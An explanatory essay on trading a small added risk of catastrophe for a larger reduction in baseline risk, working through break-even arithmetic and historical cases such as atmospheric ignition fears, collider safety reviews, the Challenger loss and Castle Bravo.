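# Accepting a Small Risk of Catastrophe to Reduce a Larger One

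## The trade and its arithmetic

A risk-for-risk trade is a decision to accept some probability of causing a catastrophe because the same action makes catastrophe less likely from other causes. A catastrophe is an outcome that kills most or all people or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Such choices have come up in nuclear testing, particle physics, virology, deterrence and the development of artificial intelligence (AI). For example, if catastrophe is already 20% likely, may someone add 0.3 percentage points of risk to reduce the risk from other causes?

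Baum (2019), in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, worked through a real proposal with this structure. Nuclear explosives could push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth, but a policy of using them that way might also make nuclear war more likely. If other methods can deal with most asteroids, the explosives matter only for the largest and most imminent ones, which are rare. The effect on war is much harder to judge. Baum thought that the policy would probably raise the total risk, and said that he had low confidence in this. (Some of the wars in question would fall short of catastrophe as defined above, but the structure is the same.)

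Even people who oppose gambling with extinction tend to leave room for such trades. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that humanity should refuse every gamble with extinction from now on, as a fixed rule that people follow even when their own calculation favours breaking it. But the essay makes an exception for AI that convincingly lowers the overall risk of extinction, though it calls the idea that AI could cancel out its own danger perhaps "a far cry". Deciding whether the exception applies in a given case begins with arithmetic.

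### A worked example

The calculation starts with the baseline risk, the total probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the action. This is rarely zero. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues more generally that once any risky technology exists, halting development is also risky, and further development can sometimes lower the total risk.

A baseline of 20% is high, but other estimates come close to it. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) uses 20% per century as the pessimist's figure and cites two of them. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100. These figures are people's judgements rather than measurements.

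Now suppose that the world is in one of two scenarios and nobody knows which. Scenario A has a weight of 0.75, meaning a 75% chance of being the true one, and carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. Scenario B has a weight of 0.25 and carries a 50% chance. (For a concrete picture, A could be a future in which the great powers get along, and B one in which they arm against each other.) The baseline risk is the weighted sum:

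0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 7.5% + 12.5% = 20%

An available action cuts the risk in B from 50% to 47% and leaves the risk in A unchanged. In both scenarios, the action also has a 0.3% probability of causing a catastrophe itself, which is called the added risk.

Leave the added risk out for a moment. Three percentage points off a scenario with a quarter of the weight is 0.75 points off the total, which brings it to 19.25%. Then put the added risk back in. Humanity comes through only if the action does not cause a catastrophe (99.7%) and nothing else does either (80.75%). If the two are independent, the chance of both is

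0.997 × 0.8075 ≈ 0.805

The total risk is therefore 19.49%. The action adds 0.3 percentage points of risk, but the total is still about 0.5 percentage points lower than it would be without the action.

Adding 0.3 points to 19.25% gives 19.55%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the cases in which the action would cause a catastrophe and something else would have caused one anyway. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, make the same correction for a person who faces an extinction risk M and a personal risk of death m. That person's total chance of dying is M + m − Mm.

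The difference is small here, but people seem to make mistakes when survival depends on a product of probabilities. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) had 2,072 participants allocate resources among several independent risks, and the participants put too little into the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. For a trade like this one, spending five minutes writing out the multiplication is probably more reliable than gut feeling.

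### The break-even risk

How large could the added risk be before the action stopped being worth it? Let S be baseline survival, which is 0.80 in the example. Let D be the gain in survival before the added risk counts against it, which is 0.0075. With an added risk of q, survival after the action is (1 − q)(S + D). The action changes nothing overall when this equals S:

(1 − q)(S + D) = S

q = D / (S + D)

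This value of q is the break-even risk, the added risk at which the action leaves the total probability of catastrophe unchanged. Here it is 0.0075 / 0.8075, or about 0.93%. The actual added risk of 0.3% is roughly a third of that, so on these numbers the action lowers the total.

A break-even risk differs from a ceiling, the probability of harm above which someone refuses an action whatever its benefits. A person could accept all the arithmetic above and still set a ceiling of one in a million.

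The margin is also thinner than a factor of three suggests, because small changes to the inputs use it up:

| Risk in B after the action | Added risk | Total risk after the action | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 0.3% | 19.49% | 0.93% |
| 49% | 0.3% | 19.99% | 0.31% |
| 47% | 1% | 20.06% | 0.93% |

If the action takes B only to 49%, the gain shrinks to about one part in ten thousand. If the added risk is really 1%, the action does harm, and it is easy to misjudge a probability this small by a factor of three. The result also depends on the weight given to B. With a weight of 0.10, the baseline is 14% and the break-even risk is 0.35%, which leaves almost no room for error.

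Side effects on scenario A are the easiest thing to miss. A has three times the weight of B, so a rise of one percentage point in A, from 10% to 11%, cancels the entire three-point cut in B. Such side effects are plausible. The EA Forum's *compound existential risk*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, gives the example of climate change, which might raise international tensions and so set off a race to build AI. These effects belong in D, which can be negative.

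D also has an upper limit, because an action can't remove more risk than exists. Thorstad reports that Ord estimates the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in ten thousand over the next century. An action that eliminated all of this risk and affected no other would have a break-even risk of about one in ten thousand. An added risk of 0.3% would be about thirty times that.

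*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies this reasoning to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy. It finds it unclear whether such AI would raise or lower the risk of extinction from other causes, and the risk from misaligned AI looks several orders of magnitude larger than any risk the AI could remove. If that is right, the claim that AI will protect us from asteroids and pandemics does not justify building it. A company can reply that its rivals will build the AI anyway, so the baseline already includes their risk and only the company's marginal risk counts, meaning the risk its own action adds. This reply changes the calculation a great deal, but it depends on the claim about the rivals being true.

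All of this treats catastrophes as equally bad. The EA Forum's *Total existential risk* defends comparing existential risks by probability alone, arguing that they usually differ little in severity. But the definition used here also includes disasters that kill most people and leave some alive. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that a war that kills everyone would be many times worse than one that kills 99% of humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general formula as expected loss = probability of the event × average loss if it happens. It warns that an extinction probability means little without its time horizon, its assumptions and a definition of what counts.

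This distinction can change whether the trade is worth making. Suppose the added 0.3% is a chance of extinction, the catastrophes risked in A and B would leave survivors who rebuild, and extinction is k times as bad as those catastrophes. The break-even risk becomes D / (k − 1 + S + D), because the action can now also turn a survivable catastrophe into extinction. With k = 10, the break-even risk drops from 0.93% to under 0.08%, which is less than the added 0.3%, so the trade is a bad one.

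### Why a large baseline makes the trade look cheap

If baseline survival is only 0.2, the same gain of D = 0.0075 gives a break-even risk of 0.0075 / 0.2075, or about 3.6%. The action raises the chance of survival by as much as before, but it can carry almost four times the added risk, because roughly four in five of the catastrophes it might cause would strike worlds that something else was going to ruin.

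Economists know a version of this from studying how much people pay to reduce their own risk of death. Pratt and Zeckhauser call it the "dead-anyway" effect in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*. Breyer and Felder (2005) explain in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* that a person's willingness to pay for a small reduction in risk rises with the risk the person already faces. Money is worth less to people after they die, so someone who is likely to die gives up little by spending it. In a risk-for-risk trade, people give up safety instead of money, and that safety is also worth little if the world would end anyway.

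But *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay* (2024), following work by Louis Eeckhoudt and James Hammitt, describes an opposite effect called "why bother", in which demand for reducing one risk falls as a second risk rises. For example, curing a disease benefits a patient less if the patient is about to die of another.

The 3.6% figure is somewhat doubtful because it comes from lowering S while holding D fixed, and whether D stays fixed depends on why the baseline risk is high. Suppose that scenarios A and B are as before, but humanity also faces a third, independent hazard that it has a 25% chance of surviving and that the action does not affect. This hazard lowers S to 0.2, but it also cuts the gain by three quarters, so D falls to about 0.0019 and the break-even risk is 0.93% again. A high baseline risk raises the break-even risk only if the action still delivers its full gain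 in total survival, and the claim that we are probably doomed anyway does not establish that it does.

### When the added risk and the baseline risk are connected

The formula also assumes independence: that the action is as likely to cause a catastrophe in a world that would have survived as in one that would not. To drop that assumption, let s be the share of the added risk that falls on worlds that would otherwise have survived. The true cost of the action is then q × s, and the break-even risk is D / s. (Under independence s equals S + D, which gives back the earlier formula.)

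At one extreme, all of the added risk falls on worlds that would have survived. Then s = 1, the full 0.3 points count, the total is 19.55%, and the break-even risk is 0.75%. At the other extreme, all of it falls on worlds that would have been lost anyway. Then it adds nothing to the total, which is 19.25%, and there is no break-even risk because the action never destroys a world that would have survived.

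Where a real case falls between these depends on whether the two risks share a cause. The chance that a physics experiment would destroy the planet has nothing to do with whether nations are heading for war, so it is fair to treat those risks as independent. With AI, the risks can be linked. Suppose that a company is unsure whether a certain way of training AI produces systems that escape human control, and that its rivals will use the method regardless. If the method is dangerous, the rivals would probably have caused a disaster themselves, so much of the risk the company adds falls in cases where a disaster would have happened anyway. But if the rivals would have held back or been more careful, an accident at the company causes a disaster that would otherwise not have happened.

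The connection can also come from the two scenarios in the example. If the overall added risk stays at 0.3% but all of it arises in A, the added risk within A is 0.4%. Of the worlds lost to it, 90% would otherwise have survived, so the overall chance of survival falls by 0.27 percentage points. If it all arises in B, the added risk there is 1.2%, but only 53% of those worlds would otherwise have survived, so the fall is 0.16 points. If the risk is spread evenly across both scenarios, the fall is 0.24 points. The loss therefore depends on where the danger arises, but it is well above zero in each case.

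The independence assumption matters much more when the baseline risk is high. At S = 0.2, the break-even risk was 3.6% under independence. If the added risk falls entirely on worlds that would have survived, it is 0.75%, the same as in the safer world. The higher figure depends on assuming that most of the added harm would occur in worlds where catastrophe would have happened anyway. Anyone who wants to justify a gamble has a motive to assume this, so it seems fair to ask them to identify the specific cause shared by the accident they might create and the disaster that would have happened without it.

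### What survival is worth: Thorstad's model

Nothing so far has depended on how long or how good humanity's future would be. Taking these into account requires expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

Thorstad's "Simple Model", which he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, makes three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value v. Every century carries the same risk r of existential catastrophe. And every such catastrophe is an extinction, after which there is no more value. The expected value of the future is then

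V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of catastrophe is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, but at 0.1% it is worth almost a thousand.

A world that survives the current century gains that century's value, v, plus a future worth V, the same as the one it faced at the start. The total is v/r, where r is the risk per century, so survival is worth five centuries at a risk of 20% and a thousand at 0.1%. Thorstad's main results follow from this. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f removes f × r of risk, which is worth fr × v/r = fv, whatever r is. An action that halves the risk is therefore worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. A cut of fixed size is worth less when the starting risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2% per century, but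 a two-hundredth of a century if it is 20%.

This is awkward for the many people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. If risk is high and stays high, saving the world this century mostly means that it ends a few centuries later. Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one raises the value of saving it only a little. If value grows in proportion to time, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth half a century at r = 20%, and 50 centuries at r = 0.2%. Growiec and Prettner similarly conclude from economics that extinction risk acts as a discount rate, so people who come to see it as higher become more impatient and have less incentive to pay to prevent it.

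The risk in later centuries affects how much the trade is worth but not whether it is worth making, as long as the gain and the loss are both changes in the chance of surviving this century. If the 20% baseline is this century's risk, the action raises that chance by about 0.51 percentage points. This gain is worth about 0.025v if later centuries are just as dangerous, and about 5v, two hundred times as much, if the risk drops to 0.1% per century afterwards. The break-even risk is 0.93% in both cases, because the value of survival multiplies the gain and the loss alike.

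The calculation is different when the action brings other benefits, such as wealth or cures for diseases. Suppose that an action adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and does nothing for survival. If the risk stays at 20% forever, a surviving world is worth 5v, and the action is justified if it makes this century about 1.5% better. If the risk drops to 0.1% after this century, a surviving world is worth 1,000v, and the action would have to make this century about four times as good. So lasting pessimism makes it easier to justify gambling with humanity for ordinary benefits, a conclusion I doubt many pessimists would welcome.

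Permanent reductions in risk also break the symmetry. On the Simple Model, cutting the risk by a fraction f in *every* century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. At r = 20%, a permanent 10% cut raises the value of the future from 4v to about 4.56v. Someone could accept a one-off added risk of up to 12% to get it, compared with 2.4% for the same cut in this century alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes this type of comparison for faster scientific progress, weighing an additional year in a dangerous period against a permanently lower yearly risk of extinction.

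The usual way to combine high risk now with a valuable future is to suppose that the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan: risk stays high for N centuries and then drops to a low level for good. With a risk of 20% during the perils, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk has these values:

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
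|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The dangerous period has to be short, and the risk afterwards has to be extremely low. *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad's later version of the argument, compares two people. One has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend but a long life ahead if they survive, so they should do a lot to get through the weekend. The other faces the same daily risk for a whole year. They will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time.

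Thorstad doubts that the perils will end so conveniently. Pessimists think risk is high because new technology is dangerous, and future technology will be more powerful. He thinks the best argument on the other side is Leopold Aschenbrenner's: as societies get richer, they value extra consumption less and safety more, so they spend enough on safety to drive the risk down. Thorstad answers that in this model the risk comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists think it comes from technology. He adds that the model assumes the world allocates its resources optimally, which it does not do for global public goods. He leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the perils, which many people in AI have in mind. A commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that success with AI would bring lasting safety, with no further draws from "the extinction urn".

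The assumption of a constant risk can itself be challenged. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on the EA Forum, objects to a model in which the risk never falls below 0.01% a year. At that rate, which is about the 1% per century in the top row of the table, the chance of surviving another million years is about 10⁻⁴³, so the model comes close to assuming that long-lived civilisations are impossible. The much lower risk in the bottom row leaves a 37% chance of surviving that long.

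*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that nobody knows the future level of risk, and that averaging over the possibilities favours the optimistic ones. If the risk per century after this one is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%, the average risk is about 10%, which on its own would make the future worth nine centuries. But the average value of the future is about 500 centuries, since nearly all of it comes from the low-risk case. The action that added 0.3% to the risk for the sake of prosperity would then have to make this century about two and a half times as good to be worthwhile, whereas someone certain of the 20% risk would require only a 1.5% improvement.

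## Estimating a very small probability of catastrophe

The worked example assumed an added risk of 0.3%. In a real case, someone has to estimate that risk, which is hard to do even to within a factor of ten when the event has never happened.

People usually estimate a probability by counting how often something happens. To show with 95% confidence that a procedure fails no more than once in a thousand tries, an engineer would need about 3,000 tries in a row without a failure. If the true rate were exactly one in a thousand, a run that long without a failure would happen only 5% of the time. Nobody can collect such a record for a catastrophe, because the first failure ends the experiment, and many of the actions in question happen only once.

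The estimate has to come from an argument about how the disaster would happen and how likely each step is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, says that probabilities in most risk management are imprecise, contested and drawn from experts' qualitative judgements, and that people who have to choose have nothing better to work with. This is a good reason to use rough numbers, but how far to trust them depends on how likely the argument behind them is to be wrong.

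### When the safety argument might be wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is really the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The argument may contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake is probably much larger than one in a billion. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

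P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. The total is the risk if the argument is sound plus the risk if it is flawed, each weighted by its probability.

Take the claimed one in a billion and a 1% chance that the argument is flawed. The first part of the sum is 0.99 × one in a billion. The second part depends on how dangerous the action would be if the argument turned out to be wrong:

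| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Multiple of the claimed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 91 million | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In every row after the first, the claimed figure makes up less than a tenth of the total. If the researchers recalculated it as one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example from a talk by Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had analysed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. He put the chance of a black-hole disaster there below 10⁻⁴⁰. For the total risk to be that low, the chance that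 the argument is flawed, multiplied by the risk if it is, would also have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody can be that sure of an argument.

The correction matters less when the claimed risk is larger. Ord and colleagues note that it might turn 10% into 10.001%, a change nobody would care about. Risks of a few parts in a thousand fall in between. In the running example, a 5% chance of a flaw and a 13% risk given a flaw would raise the added risk from 0.3% to the break-even point.

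Ord and colleagues collected rough evidence on how often careful arguments are flawed. One statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones do, and some papers with serious mistakes are never retracted. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. None of these rates applies directly to a physics safety report, and many errors don't change a paper's conclusion. Still, a 1% chance of a flaw does not look especially pessimistic.

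To find where an argument could be flawed, Ord and colleagues separate the background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculation. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin worked out from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because he knew nothing of radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If the theory is 99.9% likely to be adequate, the model 99% likely to be adequate given the theory, and the calculation 99.9% likely to be correct, the argument has about a 98.8% chance of being sound.

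The risk given a flaw is harder to estimate, and the table shows how much depends on it. One way to estimate it is to ask how dangerous the action would have seemed if nobody had made the safety argument. For something like dropping a pencil, there is no reason to expect any harm. Ord and colleagues give the same answer to the worry that their formula would forbid everything. No plausible mechanism connects a dropped pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out.

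Another objection is that uncertainty about an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than claimed. In general it could, but a claimed risk of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more. To allow for the possibility that their own method is mistaken, Ord and colleagues suppose, pessimistically, a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value. If the method alone would raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the result with this allowance is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the original claim.

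### Igniting the atmosphere

The best-known attempt to rule out a man-made catastrophe began in the summer of 1942, when a group of American physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller was studying whether an atomic explosion could set off a much larger fusion bomb. Teller noticed that the heat would exceed anything that had ever occurred on Earth. It might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, or hydrogen in the oceans, and the energy released might keep the reaction going until it spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the physicists immediately did further calculations and convinced themselves, Teller included, that a runaway reaction was impossible. It had looked possible only because Teller had deliberately made pessimistic assumptions.

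The famous number was published much later, in a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck about a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes it at length. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation put it slightly lower. According to the same article, he also said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting a risk of three in a million.

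There are good reasons to doubt the number. Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced it. He asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had already written in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." On the other hand, Kent found no sign that Compton ever corrected Buck's article, although it made him look like a man who had gambled with everyone's lives. So Compton probably did say it, and three in a million may be roughly what he considered acceptable. The claim that a calculation came out just below the limit is almost certainly wrong. (Later retellings have not helped. Scientific American's *Bethe,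 Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.)

The main written analysis is a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dated August 1946, a year after the first atomic test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945. The wartime physicists had done earlier calculations, but this report could not have informed the decision to go ahead with Trinity. Some accounts get the order wrong. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, for example, puts the report six months before the test.

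Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen nuclei would heat the air with the rate at which the hot air would lose energy as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. Where the physics was uncertain, they exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows. Even so, the losses exceeded the heating at every temperature, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the highest temperatures. Reaching those temperatures would have meant heating a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius, far beyond the capability of any bomb then under consideration, and a further effect would have removed still more energy from air that hot. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also mentioned a remote possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated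 way they had not considered, and recommended further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The report gives no probability of catastrophe, and Kent stresses that nobody could derive one from it. In the formula, the risk is zero if the argument is sound, so all of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is mistaken. Bethe was right that the atmosphere either can burn or cannot, but the people who approved Trinity could have been wrong about which, and they needed some idea of how likely that was.

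A mistake in one argument is less likely to matter if a separate argument reaches the same conclusion. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, Bethe argued that nuclear reactions would be less frequent in the material around a bomb than inside stars, and that even in the sun, protons react with carbon so slowly that the carbon would last for several million years. According to Inside Science, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory reported in the 1970s, after a new public scare, that very conservative calculations had again found ignition completely impossible. Because several lines of reasoning agree, it seems fair to treat the risk as negligible today.

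The decision in 1945 was based on much less. Ord complains that secrecy kept outside experts from reviewing the calculations, and that the scientists, who wanted their country to have the bomb, were prone to motivated thinking. He also thinks a handful of scientists in one country had no right to decide for everyone else.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

People had similar fears about particle accelerators before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York in 2000, and before the LHC started in 2008. They worried about three kinds of disaster. A collision might create a tiny black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Or it might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, creating a bubble that expanded at the speed of light and destroyed everything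 inside it.

The standard reply is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, some with more energy than the LHC can produce. The LHC Safety Assessment Group (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, also counted the collisions on the Sun, white dwarfs and neutron stars. All these bodies still exist, so the collisions are presumably harmless.

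The reply is incomplete because a cosmic ray hits something nearly at rest, so whatever it creates flies off at high speed and may pass through matter without reacting. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products can be slow enough to stay. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a safety study for Brookhaven, therefore also relied on cosmic rays colliding with each other in interstellar space. Any strangelets from those collisions would slow down, drift into the clouds that form new stars, and eventually blow the stars up. Dar and colleagues used the observed number of supernovae to calculate that RHIC's risk was below two in a billion per year.

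This is an upper bound, and Kent (who wanted a far stricter limit for such experiments) stresses that a bound differs from an estimate. The risk is no higher than the bound, and may well be zero. Physicists also made the opposite mistake of treating a bound as more reassuring than it was. Dar and colleagues described theirs as showing that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but a bound of two in a billion per year allows a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that period. The first version of the Brookhaven review called a bound of one in 5,000 part of "a comfortable margin of error", a description the reviewers removed after Kent objected. They maintained that theory alone was enough to rule out the danger, which Kent accepts is a defensible position.

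Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their result. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The later case that black holes from the LHC would be harmless was stronger because it gave three arguments in sequence. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that stopped inside the Earth. If they are both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

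A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. If each has a 1% chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. If they share an assumption that could be wrong, that chance could be as high as 1%. The LHC arguments rely on somewhat different physics, which makes a shared flaw less likely, though the same physicists put them together.

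Ord and colleagues still thought that the safety report did not settle the question. They assumed only a one-in-10,000 chance that it had a serious flaw. To keep expected deaths below 1,000 in a world of 6.5 billion people, the probability of catastrophe if the report was flawed would then have to be under 0.15%, and they saw no argument establishing that. A physicist might answer that most of the general reasons for thinking the collisions harmless would still hold if the report failed. That seems plausible, but nobody had written that argument down and checked it.

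### What survivors can infer from surviving

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a subtler problem with the cosmic-ray argument. The Earth's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers can only find themselves in places that have survived. For example, suppose two universes each started with a million Earth-like planets, and cosmic rays are harmless in the first but have destroyed all but ten of the planets in the second. The inhabitants of those ten would look back on billions of peaceful years, just as people in the first universe would, and could wrongly conclude that cosmic rays are harmless.

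*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the same bias with a simple model of a past disaster, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. Suppose, for illustration, that the eruption had a 50% chance of happening and would have left only a 10% chance that humans would be here now. Then 5% of all possible histories contain both the eruption and humans, and 50% contain humans without the eruption. The eruption therefore happened in 5/55, or about 9%, of the histories with humans. Someone who took that as the true probability would underestimate the danger more than fivefold. If the disaster always prevented humans from appearing, they would never find one in their past, however likely it was.

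The bias affects some kinds of evidence less than others. Our existence hardly depends on a distant white dwarf, so if collisions destroyed white dwarfs, astronomers should be able to notice that they were missing. This check works for black holes and strangelets, which do their damage locally, but not for a collapse of empty space, which would spread at the speed of light and reach us without warning.

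Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem by looking at when planets formed. If disasters of this kind were frequent, they reasoned, most observers should live on planets that formed early. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural disasters that destroy a planet happen less than once per billion years. They combined this result with earlier work on colliders and estimated the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year.

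*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* claims that this reasoning contains a fundamental error. If disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving a given number of years is the same whenever it formed, so we cannot infer the rate from the date of its formation. The inference works only if disasters at any time since the Big Bang would also have stopped planets from forming. A collapse of empty space would do that, but it is much less clear that strangelets or black holes would.

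This episode is evidence about both halves of the formula. RHIC had been running for five years before anyone published the selection problem, which suggests flaws in expert safety arguments are fairly common. But Tegmark and Bostrom's correction put the risk even lower than the earlier bound, so if it is right, the flaw did not make the experiment dangerous.

### Comparing estimates with outcomes: the Shuttle and Castle Bravo

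Estimates of smaller disasters are easier to check, because people survive to compare the estimates with what happened. Neither of the two cases here was a catastrophe in the sense used so far.

After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at about 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*, which is a rate of about 1 in 68 flights.

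The chance of losing at least two in 135 flights is about 39% if the risk is 1 in 100 per flight, and about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000. The engineers' estimate was clearly much closer. Two losses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, though, and any rate from about 0.2% to 5% per flight would fit reasonably well.

The flight record could not have settled the dispute beforehand. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all be safe, so managers who saw those flights as proof of safety were reading far too much into them. *Challenger*'s engineers had no large trials to draw on either, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes, and had to judge the risk from what they knew of the machine.

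The other case is Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll in March 1954. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that the designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. Other accounts give the forecast as 5 megatons, or as a range of 4 to 8. The fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers thought that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion, but lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, and supplied much of the energy. Fallout spread over parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The number of deaths is disputed.

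Ord uses Castle Bravo to question how much anyone should have relied on the ignition calculations. Some of the best physicists in the world had spent longer on the bomb's yield, with better knowledge of fusion, and still got it badly wrong. The yield was a best guess, whereas the ignition report exaggerated every danger its authors knew about. But exaggerating known dangers gives no protection against a reaction that nobody has included. The designers of Castle Bravo left one out, and the ignition report acknowledged that it might have too.

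Both cases are famous because the estimates failed, so we cannot use them to infer how often such estimates fail. Nielsen says he is glad the physicists were wrong about lithium-7 rather than nitrogen.

### How to report an estimate

A report should make clear whether its number is a measured frequency, an upper bound, the output of a model or a guess. Compton's figure of three in a million was still appearing in print as a calculated probability 16 years after Buck's article. The report should also give a range that allows for the model being wrong. The forecast range for Castle Bravo was 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb's yield was nearly twice the upper limit.

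Suppose the argument for the one-in-a-billion figure above has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that the risk if it is flawed could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in ten. The total risk could then be anywhere from about one in a million to one in a thousand. A decision also requires a single figure, which should be the average, because the high possibilities count for much more than the low ones. If one in 10,000, one in 1,000, one in 100 and one in ten are all equally likely, the average total risk is about one in 3,600. Using the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale, about one in 32,000, would understate the risk roughly ninefold.

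The next step is to identify the main source of error. Here it is the risk given a flaw, which makes the total uncertain by a factor of a thousand, so adding decimal places to the original calculation would be wasted effort. For the Shuttle, the main source of error was the reliability of parts with a short flight history, and for Castle Bravo, with hindsight, it was the list of reactions in the model.

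Finally, the report should say what evidence would change the number, and by how much. If someone found a serious mistake in the safety argument, the risk would jump to between one in 10,000 and one in ten until someone fixed it. If a second, independent argument with its own 1% chance of a flaw supported the same conclusion, the top of the range would fall from one in a thousand to about one in 100,000. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and testing the model's predictions about smaller, more common accidents. They also suggest setting a "red team", whose job is to argue that the danger is real, against a "blue team" that tries to assess it objectively.

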